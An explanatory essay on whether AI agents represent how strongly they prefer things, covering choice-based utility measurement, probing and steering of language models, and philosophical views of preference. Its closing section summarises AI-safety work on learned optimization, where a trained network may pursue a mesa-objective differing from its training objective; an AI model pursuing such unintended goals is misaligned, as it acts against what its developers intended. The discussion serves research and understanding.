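# Do artificial agents represent how strongly they prefer things, and what would that show about their goals?

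## What preference strength is and how it is measured from choices

Preference strength is how much an agent favours one option over another, as distinct from which one it favours. Psychologists and economists have tried to measure it in people for about a century, mainly by studying people's choices. Researchers now apply the same methods to artificial agents, both language models and smaller neural networks that learn to navigate mazes by trial and error.

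In a typical experiment, a language model receives two questions like those people post on Quora, such as a request to explain a concept and a request for relationship advice. The model names its choice on the first line of its reply and then has to answer that question. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 900 such pairs each in *AI Revealed Preferences*. Such experiments measure what economists call revealed preferences, which are inferred from what an agent chooses rather than from what it says about itself.

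Suppose that one model takes the explanation over the advice in nine pairs out of ten. A natural summary is that the model likes explaining a good deal more than advising. That summary can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence:

- The model's choices fit a scale. An observer can give each option a number, called its utility, and the numbers predict how often the model picks one option over another.
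- The model encodes a scale. Some quantity inside the network tracks how favourable each option is to the model.
- The encoded scale drives the choice. If the quantity changed, the model would choose differently.

Utilities summarise an agent's choices, so they don't by themselves show whether the agent represents how strongly it prefers things, or whether it uses that representation to choose. Choices can fit a scale that the agent doesn't represent at all. Chess ratings, for example, predict how often one player will beat another, but players don't win because of a rating stored in their heads. A network could also encode how favourable an option is and then choose on other grounds.

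### Ranking and strength

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Any numbers that put the cities in this order describe the ranking, so Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could be 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 2 and 100. These numbers are ordinal utilities, because only their order means anything. They don't show whether Bangkok is almost as good as Cardiff, with Amsterdam far behind, or barely better than Amsterdam, though the traveller probably knows. Utilities are cardinal when the sizes of the gaps between them do show this, and the strength of a preference between two options is the size of the gap between their utilities.

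The distinction between the order of preferences and their strength matters when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one pair of prizes has ordinal utilities of 2 and 4, and another pair has 0 and 5. A coin toss over the first pair averages 3, and a coin toss over the second averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 preserves the order of all four prizes but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now ranks higher. Ordinal utilities therefore cannot guide a choice between gambles. They also cannot support a common value scale, which is a single measure of all an agent's options that lets it trade off unlike things.

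For much of the twentieth century, economists did not use the concept of preference strength. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, trace this to the discovery that a ranking of goods is enough to derive the essentials of consumer demand theory. Within that theory, it makes no sense to say that someone prefers hot chocolate to coffee more than she prefers tea to herbal tea. Choosing coffee over tea shows which drink a person prefers, but not how strongly. The economist R. G. D. Allen wrote in 1935 that comparisons of preference strength could not show up in acts of choice and had to rest on introspection.

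Two ways of measuring preference strength from choices became standard. An experimenter can offer the same choice many times and count how often the agent picks each option, or can attach probabilities to the options and find out what odds the agent will accept.

### Strength from repeated choices

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone used people's inconsistency to measure how far apart two things are in their judgment. Someone who compares the same two specimens of handwriting on several occasions does not always favour the same one. Thurstone supposed that each specimen produces an inner reaction that fluctuates, and that the person favours whichever specimen produces the higher reaction at the time. The closer the two specimens' typical reactions are, the more often the verdict reverses, so the rate of reversal measures the distance between them.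 In the simplest version, the fluctuations follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve of the same width for every specimen. Thurstone called the resulting scale "at best an artificial construct" and did not claim to have found anything in the head.

Studies of AI systems often use a close relative, the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to work on chess by Ernst Zermelo in 1928, which Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered in 1952. The model is one equation:

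ln [ P(A over B) / P(B over A) ] = u(A) − u(B)

P(A over B) is the probability that the agent picks A when offered A and B, and u is utility. The ratio on the left is the odds of choosing A, so the model equates the logarithm of the odds with the gap in utility. If an agent picks A 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 and the utility gap is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. Thurstone's version uses the normal curve instead of the log-odds, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually give very similar fits. Elo ratings, used for official chess rankings since the 1960s according to *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017), are in effect Bradley–Terry utilities in smaller units. One unit of utility equals about 174 Elo points (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10).

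| How often A beats B | Gap in Bradley–Terry utility | Gap in Elo points | Gap on Thurstone's scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 70 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 147 | 0.74 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 241 | 1.19 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 382 | 1.81 |
| 97% | 3.48 | 604 | 2.66 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 798 | 3.29 |

The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone columns stay nearly proportional up to about 80% and then diverge. The measured strength of a very lopsided preference therefore depends noticeably on which shape of noise the experimenter assumed. This applies to gaps as large as the 600 Elo points that Wang and colleagues report between the most and least favoured kinds of question.

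Preference strengths are more than relabelled percentages because gaps on a single scale have to add up. Suppose an agent picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. The gaps are 1.39 and 0.85, so A should be about 2.2 above C, and the agent should pick A over C about 90% of the time (91% in Thurstone's version). If it instead picks A over C only 60% of the time, its choices still rank A above B and B above C, but no single scale fits the strengths. On such a scale, A's lead over C would be larger than its lead over B, so the agent would pick A over C at least 80% of the time, whatever shape the noise takes, provided it is the same for every pair.

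Three options allow only one such check, but a larger set allows many more. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small networks to move through mazes by reinforcement learning. A program scores the agent's behaviour with a number, the reward, and adjusts the network so that behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely. Their agents received +1 for reaching a goal object, such as a red cross, and −0.1 for every other step. Training produces a policy, which is a rule (here a neural network) that turns the current picture of the maze into probabilities of moving up, down, left or right. Brown and Young then placed each trained agent in mazes with two objects, ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object the agent reached first. The pairs involve only 24 objects, so 24 scores have to account for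 276 sets of frequencies, and they could fail to fit in many ways.

To test this, Brown and Young divided the pairs into four parts, fitted the scores to three of them and predicted the fourth. This is the usual test of whether choices are coherent, meaning that one set of utilities can reproduce them, including choices left out of the fitting. They counted a prediction as right if it named the object that the agent reached more often. The agent with the 80, 70 and 60% pattern could pass that test, so high accuracy is better evidence for a consistent ranking than for consistent strengths. Even if one ordering fits well, another model may fit better. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several orderings predict language models' pairwise choices better than one.

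The counting method gives a finite estimate of preference strength only if the agent sometimes picks each option. If an agent picks A over B every time, the log-odds are infinite and the data set no upper limit on the gap between the two utilities. Wang and colleagues deal with this by adding a standard penalty on large utilities. They also add a term for position bias, since several of their models lean towards an option merely because of where it appears in the prompt.

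The noise also sets the unit in which fitted gaps are measured. A language model's temperature setting controls how much randomness there is in its selection of each word. If a choice is expressed in a single word, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds and therefore every fitted gap, even though the trained network is unchanged. So fitted gaps from two experiments are hard to compare unless the sampling conditions match.

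### Strength from gambles

The other method works even for an agent that always makes the same choice. Frank Ramsey proposed it in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made it standard in 1944. We can offer the traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok above Amsterdam a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. Suppose that chance is three quarters. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, the lottery is worth ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾ on average, so Bangkok also has utility ¾. If she were instead indifferent at a chance of one in ten, Bangkok would be only slightly better than Amsterdam.

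The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4, and each new number is four times the old one, plus one. Her choices determine the scale except for its zero and its unit, which can vary much as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ratios between gaps stay the same, so on either set of numbers the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. But her choices don't show how much she likes any city in absolute terms, or how her preferences compare in strength with another agent's. Two travellers could make identical choices among all these lotteries even if one would love Cardiff and the other would find it only the least bad option. The same applies to two AI systems with identical lottery utilities.

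Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved exactly when such a scale exists. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries, and its preferences must not run in a circle. If it ranks B between A and C, it must find some mixture of A and C exactly as good as B. Mixing the same chance of the same third outcome into two options must not change which one it prefers, a condition known as independence. An agent meets all four conditions if and only if it chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

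People sometimes violate the axioms of expected utility theory. In a case that the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain sum. Many of the same people also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each, so no assignment of utilities to the sums yields both preferences.

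### Why the two measurements can disagree

Gaps between lottery utilities depend on attitudes to risk as well as strength of preference. Someone might be indifferent between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing because the first $40 matters as much to her as the next $60, or because every dollar matters equally to her and she dislikes gambling. In either case, the lottery method puts $40 halfway up the utility scale. Baccelli and Mongin point out that none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions involves differences in preference, so the theorem alone doesn't justify interpreting the gaps as such differences.

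Strength of preference can be inferred from risky choices under extra assumptions, which *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* sets out. The key one is that the strength of preference between two acts, given one state of the world, should not depend on consequences that the acts share in other states. Whether real agents satisfy this assumption is an empirical question. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* provides some evidence that the two are distinct in practice, from a field study that assessed both in 253 farmers in two consecutive years.

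Choice frequencies seem to mix preference strength with a different factor, how easy the options are to compare. Baccelli and Mongin retell an example that the statistician Leonard Savage put to the psychologist Duncan Luce. A boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, leaning slightly towards the pony, and between the pony and a fancy bicycle, leaning slightly towards the bicycle. If each lean is 52 to 48, then by the sums above he should choose the fancy bicycle over the ordinary one about 54% of the time. But he chooses it without hesitation, probably because one bicycle is plainly a better version of the other, while ponies and bicycles are hard to compare.

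Dislike of risk can distort a scale built from gambles, and similarity between options can distort one built from choice frequencies. The two methods may therefore give different gaps between the same agent's preference strengths, even if neither experiment contains a mistake. Everyday action is also an imperfect measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the usual philosophical definition, that the stronger of two desires is the one the agent is disposed to act on when it can satisfy only one and all else is equal. The entry also raises the puzzle that a parent may be more ready to act for a child's benefit when wide awake than when sleepy, without wanting the child's welfare any less when sleepy.

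Baccelli and Mongin think that one kind of choice reveals preference strength directly. The philosopher Patrick Suppes imagined a woman who owns a toaster and a floor waxer and can either trade the toaster for a waffle iron or trade the waxer for a blender. To decide, she has to compare the two improvements, which means comparing how strongly she prefers each new item to the one it would replace. Suppes seems never to have run the experiment.

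### Looking inside the network

All the methods described so far measure preference strength without examining the agent's internal workings. If the agent is a neural network, researchers can also record every number it computes as it processes an input. These numbers are called activations, and a large language model produces thousands of them at each layer for each piece of text. The difficulty is finding out what they encode.

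In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two language models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and fitted a utility to each task. They then recorded each model's activations at the end of the prompt that contained the task, and trained a linear probe, a small model that predicts the task's utility from those activations. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and training sets the weights to bring the result as close as possible to the utility. How well the probe predicts the utilities of tasks outside its training set shows whether the activations contain information about what the model will favour.

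A probe can score well even if the network does not encode a valuation. If a model likes mathematics, for example, a probe could predict its choices fairly well just by detecting mathematics. Gilg and colleagues therefore distinguish a descriptive representation from an evaluative one, which encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context. In their example, a mind can represent an ice cream as cold, which is descriptive, or as good, which is evaluative. One way to separate the two is to change what the model favours while keeping the task the same, and check whether the probe's output changes.

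Steering tests whether the encoded quantity affects what the model does. The experimenter adds a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers, to the activations while the network is running and observes how the output changes. Gilg and colleagues used the probe's weights as the direction. They added it to the activations over the words of one task, subtracted it over the words of the other, and counted how often the model chose the boosted task. For comparison, they did the same with a random direction of the same size. If the probe's direction shifts choices toward the boosted task and the random direction does not, then the probe's direction can control choice, which probing alone cannot show. It is harder to show that the network relies on this direction when nobody intervenes.

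## The view that a coherent pattern of choice is all there is to a preference

Interpretationism is the view in the philosophy of mind that an agent has a desire if attributing that desire is part of the best explanation of how the agent behaves. On this view, to prefer one option to another by a certain amount is to behave in ways that a preference of that strength explains best. So if one set of utilities predicts a language model's choices, including choices not used to fit the utilities, and no simpler account predicts them as well, the model has preferences of those strengths. Researchers would not also need to find a representation of those strengths inside the network.

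The view starts from how people attribute desires to each other. We can tell that a colleague would much rather have the window seat from what she gives up to get it, though we know almost nothing about her neurons. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) similarly argues that if an advanced alien species made contact, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs and desires while being unsure whether they were built in a way that produces consciousness.

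A second reason is that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its raw weights, and it did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models, since probes usually read activations, which may be more informative than raw weights. But it shows that a system's behaviour can be obvious even when its internals are hard to read.

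Researchers who look inside an agent still need to consider its behaviour. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists conditions for counting an internal state of a language model as a belief, and one is that the system typically uses the state to generate its output. A similar condition seems right for preferences, since it would be odd to call a quantity an agent's preference if it never affected what the agent did.

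### From Ramsey to Dennett

Choices depend on beliefs as well as desires. Someone who turns down a bet on rain may not care about the prize, or may doubt that it will rain. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), Ramsey showed how to work out both from choices alone. Suppose the traveller who likes Cardiff better than Amsterdam is offered Cardiff if a coin lands heads and Amsterdam if it lands tails. If she doesn't mind swapping the two prizes, and doesn't care about the coin for its own sake, she must think heads and tails equally likely. Her choices among gambles on the coin can then place other cities on a scale of value, and the odds she accepts on other events, such as rain, show how likely she thinks they are.

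Ramsey proposed a way to measure beliefs and desires, and later philosophers turned it into an account of what it is to have them. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how those facts settle what Karl believes and wants. He answered that the right attributions make Karl's behaviour rational and give him beliefs and desires that suit his life history. The demand for rationality builds coherence into the notion of preference from the start, as the philosopher Nicholas Shea has objected. Lewis also thought that desires were physical states with the right causes and effects, so his account requires more of a person's internal workings than Daniel Dennett's does.

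Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. For a chess computer, we could calculate the behaviour of its circuits (the physical stance), rely on what its program is designed to do (the design stance), or assume that it wants to win and will find a good move (the intentional stance). Only the last is practical for an opponent at the board. Critics objected that this makes desires a convenient fiction, and Dennett replied in "Real Patterns" (1991) with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Some groups of cells, called gliders, keep their shape as they travel across the grid. An observer who tracks gliders can predict the grid with far less work than one who updates every cell, but will occasionally be wrong when something gets in a glider's way. Dennett counted a pattern as real if some description of the data is more compact than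 a complete listing of it, and on his view desires are real in the same way as gliders.

This standard also avoids attributing desires to simple devices such as thermometers. A thermometer behaves as if it wanted its reading to match the temperature, so a crude interpretationism would say it has that desire. *AI Wellbeing* describes Dennett's reply that attributing a desire must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would. Attributing a desire to a thermometer adds nothing to an ordinary account of how it works.

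### The defence of revealed preference in economics

Some economists hold a similar view, called revealed preference theory. They take preferences to be patterns in choice behaviour, so they make no claim about mental states when they attribute them. Critics reply that nobody can infer a person's preference from a choice without assuming something about what that person believes. If a man takes an empty box because he thinks there is chocolate in it, his choice does not show that he prefers empty boxes.

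Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that an economist has to describe the options as the agent sees them, which takes some mental vocabulary. But Thoma argues that the preference between those options can still be a matter of behaviour. On this view, the man chose what he took to be a box of chocolate, and his preference is the pattern of choices he makes between options described this way.

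Critics also object that a pattern of choices can't explain the choices that make it up, and that a good science should identify causes. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that both objections rest on the wrong theory of explanation. On the unificationist theory, we explain facts by bringing many of them under a few general patterns. One utility function that covers thousands of choices does this even if it describes no cause. This seems adequate for an economist who wants to predict demand, but less so for someone who wants to know what an agent would do if its inner workings changed, because that question is about causes.

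### Applying the view to language models

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that, under interpretationism, a language model's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. Interpretationism therefore attributes beliefs and desires together. On this view, a network could represent a great deal about the world and still have no desires if its behaviour were too disorganised for any set of goals to explain.

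One reason for doubt is that a bare language model only produces text, which gives it few ways to act. This is less of a concern for models that run code and operate other software. For Goldstein and Levinstein, the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. Stability matters even more for preference strength. If a model favours one task nine times in ten under one wording and four times in ten under another, no single strength explains both results, and an interpretationist would have to attribute a more complicated preference or none.

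In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers avoids the question of whether such attributions are literally true. He calls the systems we talk to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing the desire, whether or not it has a real one. Everything an interpretationist could establish from choices would also hold for quasi-preferences, but the disagreement about whether they are preferences would remain.

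### A formal measure of goal-directedness

Dennett did not specify how much better an attribution has to predict. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn his idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. A piece of cheese lies to its left or its right with equal probability, and the mouse turns toward it 80% of the time. The calculation has three steps:

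1. Posit a utility function. Here the mouse gets +1 if it reaches the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
2. Derive the behaviour that this utility function predicts. An agent can pursue a goal well or badly, so there is one prediction for each level of competence. Each is the most random policy that reaches that level, which keeps other assumptions out.
3. Find the prediction that best matches what the mouse actually does, and measure how much better it is than guessing that every action is equally likely.

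For a single decision, the predicted probability of an action *a* in a situation *s* is

P(a | s) = exp(β × EU(a, s)) / Σ exp(β × EU(a′, s))

EU is the expected utility of the action, and the sum runs over all the actions available. The number β sets the competence: at β = 0 the actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes certain. The score is then

MEG = max over β of the average of [ ln P(a | s) − ln(1/n) ]

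where *n* is the number of available actions and the average is over what the agent really does. If there are several decisions, their terms are added together.

The best fit to the mouse's behaviour is β = ln 2, which predicts a turn toward the cheese exactly 80% of the time. The average log-probability is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always turns toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that turns at random scores 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because its behaviour is equally far from random.

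MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure on a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell toward zero. Scores also fell when they enlarged the goal region and tested agents that pursued it optimally, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But when the method included a search for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high. The agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the one they were given predicted their behaviour better.

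Searching for a utility function is risky because, for any agent, some peculiar utility function assigns the highest utility to exactly what the agent did. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over outcomes, such as the location of the cheese, rather than actions. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. They also warn that defining utility over a language model's output text would not be very insightful, since that text is its action. Experiments with pairwise choices partly avoid the problem because each task appears in many pairs and must keep the same utility in all of them.

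Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such a score reflects only how well a system fits the model someone chose for it, and is not an objective measure of goal-directedness. If there is no cheese in the maze, for instance, every route is equally good, and wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. The score is then zero, which is reasonable if it measures evidence of goal-directedness, as MacDermott and colleagues intend.

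Their worry about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese or something yellow. An interpretationist can reply that these goals predict different behaviour in some situations, such as a maze with a yellow block and a white cheese. If two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation, then on this view there is no further fact about which is right. MacDermott and colleagues concede that their measure covers only the situations in which someone observed the agent, and that understanding the algorithm inside a network might identify its goals more reliably when conditions change.

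### The machine that looks everything up

The best-known objection to defining minds by behaviour comes from the philosopher Ned Block. In 1981 he imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some fixed length. It would converse as well as a person, but Block denied that it was intelligent because it would only look up each reply.

We can imagine a similar machine for preferences. The 6,000 tasks that Gilg and colleagues used form about 18 million pairs. Suppose a machine looks up each pair in a table that gives the probability of choosing the first task, and picks accordingly. It never weighs one task against another, so it seems to have no preferences, however well its choices fit a scale.

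Interpretationists can reply that attributing preferences to a machine has to summarise its behaviour compactly and predict new choices. If someone had filled in the table at random, no list of 6,000 utilities would reproduce its 18 million entries, and the machine would have no preferences on their view either. If the entries do fit a utility scale, the table still has no row for a 6,001st task. An agent with preferences can choose between that task and the others, and a few of those choices should be enough to predict the rest.

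Real networks can differ in this respect. Goldstein and Levinstein cite work by Nanda and colleagues (2023) on a network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. At first it answered every training question correctly but did badly on new ones, much as a lookup table would. With more training it learned a general method and did well on new questions too. Goldstein and Levinstein also describe a network that learned the board game Othello from games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, and played just as well after the fourth.

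But testing new cases doesn't help against Block's original machine, which already has an entry for every case. If the entries were copied from a coherent agent, they also compress as well as that agent's choices. An interpretationist could accept that this table has preferences, which few people find believable, or argue that no such table could exist. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible strings of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Any real system that chooses coherently across such a range must therefore use a more compact method than looking up answers. This is a good reason to take behaviour seriously as evidence. It also weakens the claim that behaviour is all there is to a preference, because the argument now depends on the system having the right kind of internal mechanism.

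### What strength can mean on this view

On an interpretationist view, a claim about preference strength has to improve predictions. Suppose a mouse can take one of three tunnels and chooses cheese 48% of the time, nuts 47% and lettuce 5%. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 put the foods in the right order, but at best they score 0.14 on the MEG formula. Utilities of 1.01, 1 and 0 score 0.24, because they also reflect that the mouse favours cheese over nuts only slightly and favours both over lettuce by much more. So the pattern of choice includes the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order.

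The absolute size of the differences in utility is less certain. In the corridor example, the two outcomes are 2 units apart and β is ln 2, so their product is 1.39, the Bradley–Terry gap for an 80% preference. The mouse's choices determine only this product. A mouse with a strong desire for the cheese and a poor sense of direction could turn toward it exactly as often as one with a weaker desire and a better sense of direction. Economists have proved more general results about how many utility functions fit the same choices.

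Comparing the strength of preferences between agents is harder still. Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, imagines two men, Bob and Bob\*, with closely matched lives. Bob hates running and most other things, though he hates some more than others. Bob\* loves these things, also to varying degrees. Both choose running over television, and their choices could match in every other situation too, because their utilities differ only by a constant. Yet it seems obvious that Bob\* has a stronger desire to run than Bob does.

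Williams, himself an interpretationist, first considers a stricter standard of rationality. A reasonable person prefers granary bread to white much less strongly than she prefers sitting in a warm room to being tortured to death, so an interpreter should favour utilities that keep such proportions. But Bob and Bob\* have had the same sensory experiences and seem to have the same reasons for wanting things, so this standard would wrongly give them equal desires. Williams therefore requires an interpretation to also fit how pleasant or unpleasant each man finds his experiences. An interpretationist who uses only choices as evidence has to accept that there is no fact about which of them wants to run more.

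## The view that real preferences need an inner valuation that causes choice

Realism about preferences is the view that an agent prefers one option to another only if something inside it encodes how favourable the options are, and this inner valuation helps cause the choice. On this view, a preference is strong if the encoded values are far apart. Choices are evidence of the valuation, but an agent could make the same choices without one.

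The main argument for realism is that agents that behave alike can start to behave differently when conditions change, and that their internal workings determine how. Psychologists test animals for this by making a reward lose its appeal. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson taught hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then removed the lever and used injections to make the rats ill after they ate the pellets. When the lever was returned, it no longer delivered anything, and these rats pressed it much less than rats that had no reason to avoid the pellets. But Adams also found that rats with far more practice kept pressing after the same treatment.

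During training, an observer could have explained both groups' behaviour by saying that the rats wanted sugar. The usual conclusion is that only the less practised rats pressed the lever because of how good they expected the pellets to be, while the others pressed out of habit, with the lever triggering the movement whether or not they still wanted sugar. Abel and Ho (2026) suggest in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that combining a goal with new knowledge, as the less practised rats did, is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour.

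An interpretationist can reply that pressing a lever after an illness is also behaviour, so the two groups differ in their overall pattern of choice. A realist can agree and add that the inner difference existed before the test and explains its result. This matters in practice for AI systems because developers can't test a model in every situation it will meet.

Artificial agents can differ in a similar way. DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score, estimates the total future score each joystick move will lead to and makes the move with the highest estimate. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains how it learns these estimates. After each move, DQN adjusts its estimate for that move toward the points it just received plus its estimate for the best next move, discounted a little for delay. A move that earns no points itself can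 therefore get a high estimate because of the rewards it leads to. Suppose opening a door earns nothing but gives access to a treasure worth 10 points. Once DQN estimates that taking the treasure is worth 10, its estimate for opening the door moves toward 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, if the discount is 0.9.

Someone could then train another network to copy DQN's moves, and the copy might play just as well without estimating how good any move is. Unlike DQN, PlaNet, an agent from 2018, predicts what would follow from many possible sequences of actions, estimates the total reward from each, and uses those estimates to choose. If collecting the treasure began to reduce the score, PlaNet would choose different actions as soon as its estimate of the reward changed. DQN would have to relearn the value of every move on the way to the treasure, so it resembles the habitual rats even though an inner valuation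 causes its choices. To adapt quickly, an agent needs both a valuation of outcomes and a way to predict which actions lead to them.

### Desire as represented value

In *Pleasure and Desire*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers identifies the inner valuation in people and animals with pleasure and displeasure, which he says represent adaptive value and disvalue, roughly how good or bad something is for survival and reproduction. When a person considers an action, she imagines doing it, and valuation networks in her brain respond to the imagined outcome with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. This response becomes part of how she represents the outcome. To desire the outcome is to represent it with pleasure as part of that representation. The pleasure need not be conscious, and Carruthers gives the example of gut signals that register sugar and fat.

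On Carruthers's account, preferences can literally be stronger or weaker, because pleasure comes in degrees. The scale also has a natural zero between pleasure and displeasure, which choices among lotteries cannot establish. The account therefore allows a real difference between Williams's Bob and Bob\*, who make the same choices even though one imagines a run with displeasure and the other with pleasure.

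It is less clear what would count as adaptive value for a language model. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, considers the claim that only living, self-maintaining systems have the interests that good and bad feelings require. He answers that animals also have these feelings about external events, such as reproduction, and that a non-living system could replicate the internal processes behind them.

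Butlin puts more weight on what an evaluative state does. A state that tracks something good may only be tracking a descriptive property, such as sweetness. To evaluate a thing, the state also has to motivate actions that amount to being for or against it, such as continuing an activity or withdrawing from a snake. If past conditioning makes someone turn left at a junction, reaching the junction causes an action, but the person hasn't evaluated the junction. The Go program AlphaGo has a network that evaluates possible future positions, and these evaluations make the moves leading to them more or less likely. That fits Butlin's conditions fairly well, leaving consciousness aside. He thinks DQN's estimates are more like feelings of motivation, since they complete an evaluation rather than feed into further thought. Butlin's conclusions are about experiences that feel good or bad, and a preference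 may require less.

Desire may require more than a represented goal, however. A language agent is a language model with added software, such as a memory and a list of goals, that repeatedly asks the model what to do next. Butlin accepts that such agents represent their goals, according to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, but he doubts that they desire them. One of his reasons is a case from the philosopher Warren Quinn, of a man whose inner state makes him turn on radios although he sees nothing good in doing so. Butlin adds two conditions:

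- The agent uses the goal in practical reasoning, a process that succeeds or fails according to whether the chosen actions serve the goal.
- The agent acquires and revises its goals through a process that tends to make them fit together, such as learning all of them from a common reward signal.

Joon Park and colleagues built a simulated town in which language agents planned a Valentine's Day party. Those agents fail the second condition because the designers fixed their goals. Agents trained by reinforcement learning might meet it. The abstract of Butlin's forthcoming chapter *Desire in AI*, on the philosophy directory PhilPeople, links desires in humans and animals to similar forms of learning, though the chapter considers arguments on both sides.

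Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, use "robust agency" to mean pursuing goals through particular cognitive states and processes. They distinguish it from the minimal agency of a thermostat or a program that learns noughts and crosses. The least demanding level of robust agency is intentional agency, in which states that represent what is, what ought to be and what to do together turn perceptions into behaviour. Reflective agents can also accept or reject their own beliefs and desires, and rational agents can ask whether those beliefs and desires are justified. An agent seems to need only intentional agency to strongly prefer one thing to another.

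Realism faces a problem that interpretationism avoids. An interpretationist attributes preferences only where behaviour is fairly coherent, but a realist could find several inner valuations that conflict. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, describes a buffet guest who wants both food and his friends' respect. If he favours food at one moment and respect at the next, he will undermine both aims, even if he pursues each one well. Shea concludes that realist accounts of agency should also require mechanisms that make an agent trade off its goals in a relatively stable way. A common value scale would be one such mechanism. Finding separate valuations of food and respect inside an agent would therefore not show that it has a common scale.

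### Learned objectives in AI safety

AI safety researchers reached a similar view by asking what a trained network would do in situations unlike its training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything, although its designer did.

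If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call the objective it uses its mesa-objective. They contrast this with its behavioural objective, which is the objective an ideal observer would infer from its behaviour. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective in a trivial sense, which is to behave like a bottle cap. Neither objective has to match the one used in training. Suppose a network is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It could learn the objective of reaching doors or of reaching red things, and it would behave the same way in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the first objective would lead it to a door and the second to a red object.

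This account is narrower than realism about preferences in general, because a network could value options without searching through plans. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that search gives a system coherent objectives, but they admit it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having them.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann use a broader definition, under which a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, whose designers gave it separate components for predicting events and estimating reward. But a single network could learn to do the same implicitly, with its representations of outcomes, predictions and plans spread across its weights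 and activations.

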